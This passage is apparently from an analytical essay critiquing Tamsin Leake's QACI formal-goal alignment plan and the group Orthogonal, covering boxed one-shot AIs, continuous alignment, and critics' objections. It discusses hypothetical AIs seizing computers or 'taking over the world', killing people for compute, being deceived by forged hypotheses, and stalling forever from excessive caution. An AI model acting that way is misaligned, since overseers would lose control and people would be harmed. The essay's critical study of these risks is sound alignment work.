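The 2023 formula falls somewhere between these positions. It covers many ways of replacing the file rather than depending on one. But it weights them by simplicity, speed and shared past, and none of these measures whether a person would accept the altered morning as a fair test of what Cindy would have written. So Demski's objection still stands, and Leake and Persson give a precise definition without arguing that it is the right one.

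### Which universe, and in what language?

Leake asked, under "physics embedding" in the March list of open problems, whether searching a universal program, which runs every possible computation, would be enough or whether a quantum version would be needed. Leake also asked whether a universe should have to contain a copy of Wikipedia to count as ours.

Leake and Persson choose a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealized quantum computer that can run any quantum algorithm. Each starting tape gives a different universe. They assume that some tape computes the laws of physics, rather than writing those laws down themselves. Leake argues that even if space and time are continuous, a computer can approximate them ever more closely, and people inside a good enough approximation couldn't tell the difference.

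The machine also needs a rule for how much each moment counts. Leake calls this weight "realityfluid" and thinks of it as how real or important each part of reality is, with the total fixed. In the formalization, the weight is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps. Halving it at every step would also keep the total finite, but a state a thousand steps later would then count for about 10^−301 as much, and Leake treats anything that unlikely as practically nonexistent.

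One commenter found the squared rule arbitrary and did not see why realness should depend on computing time. Leake had conceded that powers of 1.01 or 37 would work as well, and defended 2 as a natural, simple choice. But the choice affects who can deceive the AI. To make up for its delay, the forgery made 1,000 days after the question would need a description about 184 bits shorter with a power of 37, compared with 10 bits shorter with a power of 2.

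Another commenter rejected the idea that quantum probabilities measure how real a branch is. Someone replied with an example: measuring a billion identically prepared quantum bits would almost certainly give about 360 million zeros. The objector answered that, on the many-worlds view, every sequence of results occurs, and the expected frequencies appear only in the branches that already have high weight. Caring more about those branches would then be a preference. If so, QACI's builders would be making a value judgement about which Cindys count before any Cindy answers.

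Leake's list also includes "infrastructure design", which covers the formal language for the goal, the logic behind it, whether it needs a system for proving theorems, whether Cindy should write her answer in the same language, and what checksums the files should carry. Leake considered these questions premature. The signatures partly serve as checksums, but the formalization does not specify the language. It assumes a function that turns text into mathematics, so that "1+2" gives 3 and "hello" gives nothing. A real language would also have to handle the case where Cindy answers a question by calling QACI on that same question, which makes the definition circular.

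Leake and Persson believed that their version had "most critical details filled in". It defines how to locate a blob and how to replace it, and it includes a rough test of which event came first. It assumes that somebody can supply the hash, the formal language and the program for our physics. Leake and Persson don't prove that the real Cindy would outweigh the impostors. They also don't try the formula on a toy universe, although Leake had thought that experiments on blob location might be possible "to some extent".

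## Could such an AI be built, and would the strategy work?

Even if the formula finds Cindy, somebody still has to build a machine that pursues the function she wrote. This is the problem of formal inner alignment, which requires the AI to maximize its formal goal and nothing else, in a practical amount of time. There are no known replies under the March report itself, but critics argued about this half of the plan, and the strategy around it, under Leake's other posts.

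### A machine that answers one question

In ordinary inner alignment, developers train a system on examples or feedback and hope it ends up with the aims they intended. Leake expects the formal version to be "much easier" because the goal is exact and fully general, but presents this as a feeling and gives no proof.

Leake's dialogue makes the idea more concrete by requiring less of the AI. The AI receives a mathematical function that scores every possible action between 0 and 1. An action is a string of bits, such as a command for a Linux computer. The AI searches for a high-scoring string, prints it and halts. Leake calls this a one-shot AI. It takes no readings from the world, so it can't raise its score by tampering with sensors.

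This machine would not care about the world. If it could, Leake says, it would kill everyone to get more computing power for its search. The builders therefore have to isolate it so completely that it can affect the world only through the action it prints. They then run that action, which Leake expects will "almost certainly" build and launch a better AI.

The first machine's task is narrow and well defined, but confining it to a box no longer matters once its action runs. The second AI has to understand that it is part of the world it acts on, and it has to keep its goal while it rewrites itself. Leake relies on the first machine to ensure both, since launching a badly built successor would score poorly. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread, Leake predicted that the successor could have enough error correction to avoid practically all corruption until the heat death of the universe. The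 first machine would therefore have to solve much of the alignment problem by itself, in one attempt and without experiments.

The AI would also have little information to work with. When a character in the dialogue doubts that an AI could make good guesses about people, Leake's spokeswoman answers that it could ask some people. A boxed AI with no input can't do that, and has only the information its builders put into the mathematics, such as a copy of Wikipedia. The characters briefly discuss letting it fetch web pages, then drop the idea as probably too insecure.

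### Nobody knows how to write the program

In the Cindy story, the file that launches the AI is called aligned-AI-part-2.exe. One critic in that thread objected that "no one has any idea how to create" it, and thought deciding what to do with such a program was the easy part. Leake disagreed and asked how the critic would use one to save the world. The critic wasn't sure, but would probably try to work out a utility function directly instead of having simulated people do it. The critic expected that by the time anybody could write the program, either the world would have ended or research on corrigibility (making an AI accept correction) would have produced better options.

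Another commenter defended the work more narrowly, arguing that a goal that would lead to a good future is progress even if nobody can yet give it to an AI, because researchers can then see what they still need to define. The commenter compared it to quantilizers, a theoretical design in which an AI picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best. Quantilizers made a vague idea precise, though they didn't solve alignment either.

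This seems right, but it treats QACI as a contribution to theory, while Leake was offering a plan for the near future. Leake also works on the goal and the machine separately, assuming in each case that the other problem is solved, but the two have to work together. QACI's goal involves extremely long calculations, so a machine that could maximize a simpler formula might still do very badly with this one.

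Outsiders can't easily judge progress on building the AI, because Leake considers the work hazardous to publish and asked people with ideas about it to get in touch privately. Leake later unlisted some earlier posts, citing wide concern that people were careless with information that is dangerous to spread.

### Good eventually, but when?

Leake calls a goal eventually aligned if there is some level of capability above which any AI pursuing it produces good outcomes. The definition doesn't cover AIs below that level, and Leake warns that a system might "accidentally" destroy everything of value before realizing that it shouldn't have. Continuous alignment is the problem of reaching that level safely.

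Leake wanted a goal that is aligned once the AI reaches a certain level of capability, and said the builders must make sure that the system they launch is already past that level. The usual fear about trained systems is the opposite, that a chatbot may behave well until it becomes capable enough to do something else. Nobody has estimated how capable a system would need to be for QACI.

The March report calls formal alignment the only approach that Leake would have any confidence in "being continuously aligned". Four days later, Leake listed continuous alignment as an unsolved problem. The two statements are compatible if the first is about an AI staying good as it grows more capable and the second is about the period before it becomes good, but in that case Leake's confidence doesn't cover the launch.

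The same gap appears in the Effective Altruism Forum thread. A critic there argued that powerful machines would gradually come to favour whatever conditions suited their hardware, which tolerates temperatures and pressures that would kill people. Leake replied that an aligned singleton would foresee this and prevent it, by shutting itself down if necessary. Leake stated that this assumes the AI is aligned enough to object to the outcome and intelligent enough to stop it, and that people can build an AI that meets both conditions before it causes irreversible damage. The last assumption is continuous alignment again, and Leake offered no separate argument for it there.

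A commenter on the theory of change doubted that any goal could stay aligned once people and AIs came to see the world differently. The commenter argued that writing the goal in mathematics wouldn't guarantee alignment, because even mathematicians disagree about the foundations of their subject. I don't think this objection counts against the formal part of the plan, since the value of a fixed formula doesn't change when an AI revises its beliefs. It is a stronger objection to the human part, which depends on whether people would still endorse what Cindy chose.

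### Would an AI unsure of its goal be careful?

For the dangerous early period, Leake relies mainly on the hope that the AI will guess that Cindy dislikes damage and hold back. In the story, the AI still "very carefully hacks the internet, takes over the world", and perhaps turns large uninhabited areas into computers to make better guesses about Cindy's answer. A reader asked why anyone should expect it to be careful enough. If researchers had techniques that could get an AI through this step safely, the reader argued, they would probably have solved alignment already, since the hard part is getting an AI to do anything at all without destroying the world. Leake answered that the AI would be careful because its best guess about its goal implied that it should be, not because of a separate technique.

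Whether the AI waits or seizes more computers depends on how likely it thinks seizing them is to ruin something that Cindy's function values. Suppose that waiting is worth 0.5 to the AI, and that seizing the computers is worth 0.6 if it does no lasting harm and 0 if it causes such ruin. If the probability of ruin is *p*, seizing them is worth 0.6 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 0.5 when *p* is below about 17%. The AI would therefore accept a 10% chance of ruin. If the real chance were 30% but the AI estimated 10%, it would go ahead just as confidently.

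So uncertainty alone doesn't make an AI careful. The AI also needs good estimates of what Cindy would mind and what its actions will do, and an AI below the threshold for eventual alignment is likely to be poor at both. In the same thread, Leake told Abram Demski that there might be ways to check the quality of the AI's guesses before releasing it. The strategy would depend heavily on such a check, but Leake didn't describe one.

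Another commenter, who had come to support the plan after long conversations with Leake, worried about the opposite failure. Everything the AI values depends on a random file that it can identify only by exploring the world. It might be so averse to acting on the wrong guess that it would "sit around doing nothing forever". This seems less likely for an AI that maximizes expected utility, because it would act without certainty if it expected acting to be better than waiting. But if every way of learning more looked riskier than waiting, waiting would be its best choice. The one-shot design changes the problem a little because the first machine has to print something, but it could print a command that does nothing.

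### Starting with a weaker system

A commenter on the theory of change wanted alignment plans to degrade gracefully. The commenter thought a plan should not depend on solving only the hardest problem or require superintelligence to avoid catastrophe. Ideally, the builders could increase a system's capability gradually and stop as soon as it could end the immediate danger. A reader of the dialogue thought QACI demanded so much of its one-shot AI that the AI would probably have to be "strongly superintelligent to start working at all".

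Orthogonal's answer was action scoring, the later version of QACI in which Cindy's function rates the AI's actions instead of whole worlds. In simplified form:

score(*a*) = Σ prior(*h*) × match(*h*) × goodness(*a*, *h*), summed over all hypotheses *h*

Here *a* is an action and *h* is a hypothesis about the universe and where the AI is in it. The prior is the hypothesis's starting weight, the match is how well the hypothesis fits our world, and the last term is how good the action would be if the hypothesis were true. An Orthogonal researcher suggested that, besides readable advice, a weaker system could produce a "textbook from the future", and a stronger one might explain how to build a corrigible AI.

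Suppose Cindy's function gives 0.6 to a page of good advice, 0.95 to a program that launches a sound successor, and 0 to one that launches a flawed successor. An AI with an even chance of getting the program right expects 0.475 from trying, so it prints the advice, which is the graceful behaviour the commenter wanted. But if the AI wrongly puts its chances at 80%, it expects 0.76 and launches the successor. A weak system also has to guess how a very long chain of Cindys would score a page of advice, which may be harder than writing the page.

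Limiting the machine to plain text would help because people could read the advice before acting on it, though they might miss a subtle mistake. Another commenter on the dialogue asked whether the AI could settle for a decent chance of saving the world instead of maximizing it. That would also make printing the advice more attractive, but it would depart substantially from Leake's plan, which is built around maximizing.

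### One organization or better institutions?

Even a well-designed AI would have to operate in a world full of other AI systems and insecure computers. One critic of the plan's theory of change called it reckless to release such an AI into anything like the present world, however confident its designers were. The critic pointed to an internet where anyone can reach anything and to the mass of information in a few corporations' data centres. The critic also wanted people to prepare infrastructure and economic incentives for misaligned systems, in case the design was wrong, and thought that with the right institutions, a mixture of existing alignment methods might already be enough.

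Leake thought that governance could help, but that there was too little time for it to do more than buy a few years. Leake also feared that publicity about the danger would make governments want powerful AI for themselves, and thought the AI had to "get out of our hands" to save the world. Leake claimed that the plan would save most of the worlds that anything could save, but wrote that it would not save more than half of possible worlds, "or maybe even >10%".

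The critic suspected that the changes their own proposal required would not be feasible until somebody had built a first, limited system for doing alignment research, which itself requires some progress on alignment. But it is hard to answer the critic's objection that if Leake's design has an undetected flaw, a singleton leaves nobody able to correct it, whereas secure infrastructure is useful whether or not the design works.

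The plan also relied less on Orthogonal acting alone than the March report suggests. Leake thought that once Orthogonal had a design, it might ask the large AI companies to merge with it and help. In later comments, Leake moved further towards slowing AI down. Leake hoped that persuading only the current heads of the major labs might gain most of the time available, and argued that money given to groups like PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, would do more good than the same money invested in the chipmaker Nvidia. Leake admitted to having "not a very informed take" on how much money such groups could use. These views are consistent with the plan, since research that needs years benefits from delay, but they weaken the premise that coordination is too hard.

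### What became of Orthogonal

Leake already had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund when announcing Orthogonal, and said several researchers intended to join full time. Leake predicted significant progress within "months to years", and promised that when other organizations tried to buy time by restraining their AI systems, Orthogonal's work would be "the research that this time is being bought for".

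The report got a friendly response but few comments. One reader had first dismissed the group as too similar in outlook to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older organization, and expected it to reach the same dead end. After reading more, this reader still thought the group had a low chance of making a difference, but found its ideas distinctive enough to donate $15,000. Another reader was sad that so few people commented, and blamed the amount of background needed to say anything useful.

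Leake published *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* on 5 May 2023. The plan has two halves, a goal and an AI that would pursue it. Nearly all of the published work, including the formalization with Julia Persson, was on the goal, and very little was on the AI.

An outside survey of the field at the end of 2023 estimated that three people were working on QACI, with at least $438,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* named Leake and Persson and listed a single output, *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*. It put publicly announced funding for 2023–24 at $55,000, from the same fund. The two figures are hard to reconcile and may not cover the same grants. The 2024 review reported no critiques of QACI, although the previous year's survey had listed two and the comment threads contain many more.

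In 2024, more than a year after the formalization, Leake was still working on one of its foundations. Leake returned to the worry that beings inside a hypothetical universe could manipulate an AI that uses their universe as a hypothesis. Posting on LessWrong as carado, Leake described this problem, malignancy in the prior, as "a strong crux of the goal-design part of alignment".

There is little public sign of QACI in 2025 or 2026, and it is unclear whether Orthogonal is still active. Its donation page describes the group in the words Leake used to announce it in 2023. Orthogonal planned to keep hazardous work private, so a lack of publications doesn't prove that the research stopped, but it leaves outsiders with no basis for crediting the group with progress on formal inner alignment.

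In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group working on alignment theory, had founded a non-profit called Sequent because "alignment is not on track". Like Orthogonal, Sequent wants more reliable grounds for confidence in superintelligent systems, but it plans a portfolio of neglected research bets, whereas Orthogonal prioritized one agenda.

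### The models Leake set aside

Leake decided to ignore current models partly because of an argument about strong agents pursuing a coherent goal, meaning AIs that each act consistently and capably to bring about one outcome. If someone published a way to build one before solving alignment, Leake argues, everybody would soon die. Living researchers will therefore never see this happen, so they can infer little from its absence about how difficult such an agent is to build. The dialogue describes impressive language models as "what powerful AI *doesn't* look like", because they are about as impressive as AI can get without killing everyone.

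Leake compares people who ignore this to someone who survives twenty rounds of Russian roulette and concludes that the gun is broken. But surviving does make a broken gun more likely. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, a player has about a 2.6% chance of surviving twenty rounds with a working gun. By ordinary reasoning, someone who began with a 1% suspicion that the gun was broken should now put it at about 28%. Under the strongest form of the survivor argument, the figure stays at 1%, because only survivors can ask the question. One commenter called this a refusal to learn from evidence when the stakes are highest.

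Leake later gave up the strongest form, agreeing that it is wrong to make no update at all. People should learn something from still being alive, but less than they would if they could survive a takeover and observe it. The answer is therefore somewhere between the two figures, but Leake had not yet finished the mathematics needed to find it.

A commenter on the dialogue suggested a simpler explanation of the past, that humans may just need a great deal of computing power and research time to invent catastrophic AI and had not yet used enough. Another commenter pointed to ChaosGPT, a 2023 program built from a language model and told to destroy humanity, which could only generate text to itself about nuclear weapons. On this view, the danger comes from an AI's capability, and an AI can pursue a goal without being able to do much to achieve it.

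Events since then favour these commenters. By 2026, companies were running language models as agents that could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and were giving them a growing share of AI research. Clark's June issue had an item on "synthetic research interns". In the dialogue, recursive self-improvement is a discovery that somebody publishes shortly before everyone dies. The self-improvement people have seen has instead been partial and gradual, with humans still directing much of the work.

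Leake could reply, perhaps correctly, that none of these systems is a strong agent pursuing a coherent goal. But if people surviving to observe an agent is enough to show that it isn't strong, no observation could count against the argument. The reply also doesn't show that dangerous agents are close to being built. A reader of *my current outlook on ai risk mitigation*, an earlier post by Leake, had already suggested that disaster doesn't require recursive self-improvement and could follow whenever a powerful system gets locked into a mostly worthless goal.

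The decision to ignore current models has a separate weakness. Leake says in her theory of change that a strong agent might emerge from existing methods in a way that doesn't let people choose its goal. If so, "what does GPT4 want?" was a reasonable question to ask about GPT-4's successors. One commenter said at the time that they most wanted to answer questions like this, and researchers now test leading models for hidden long-term aims.

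Leake had stronger grounds for doubting that better models would make alignment easy, and Sequent's founders evidently share that doubt. Leake also accepted that current AI could help design the aligned system, and the agents of 2026 are much better suited to that work than anything available in March 2023. They could plausibly check Leake and Persson's definitions or try blob location on a toy universe. But the first objection from the Cindy thread still applies, because companies made these agents by training models on text, tasks and feedback, which is very different from giving a machine a formula and having it maximize only that.
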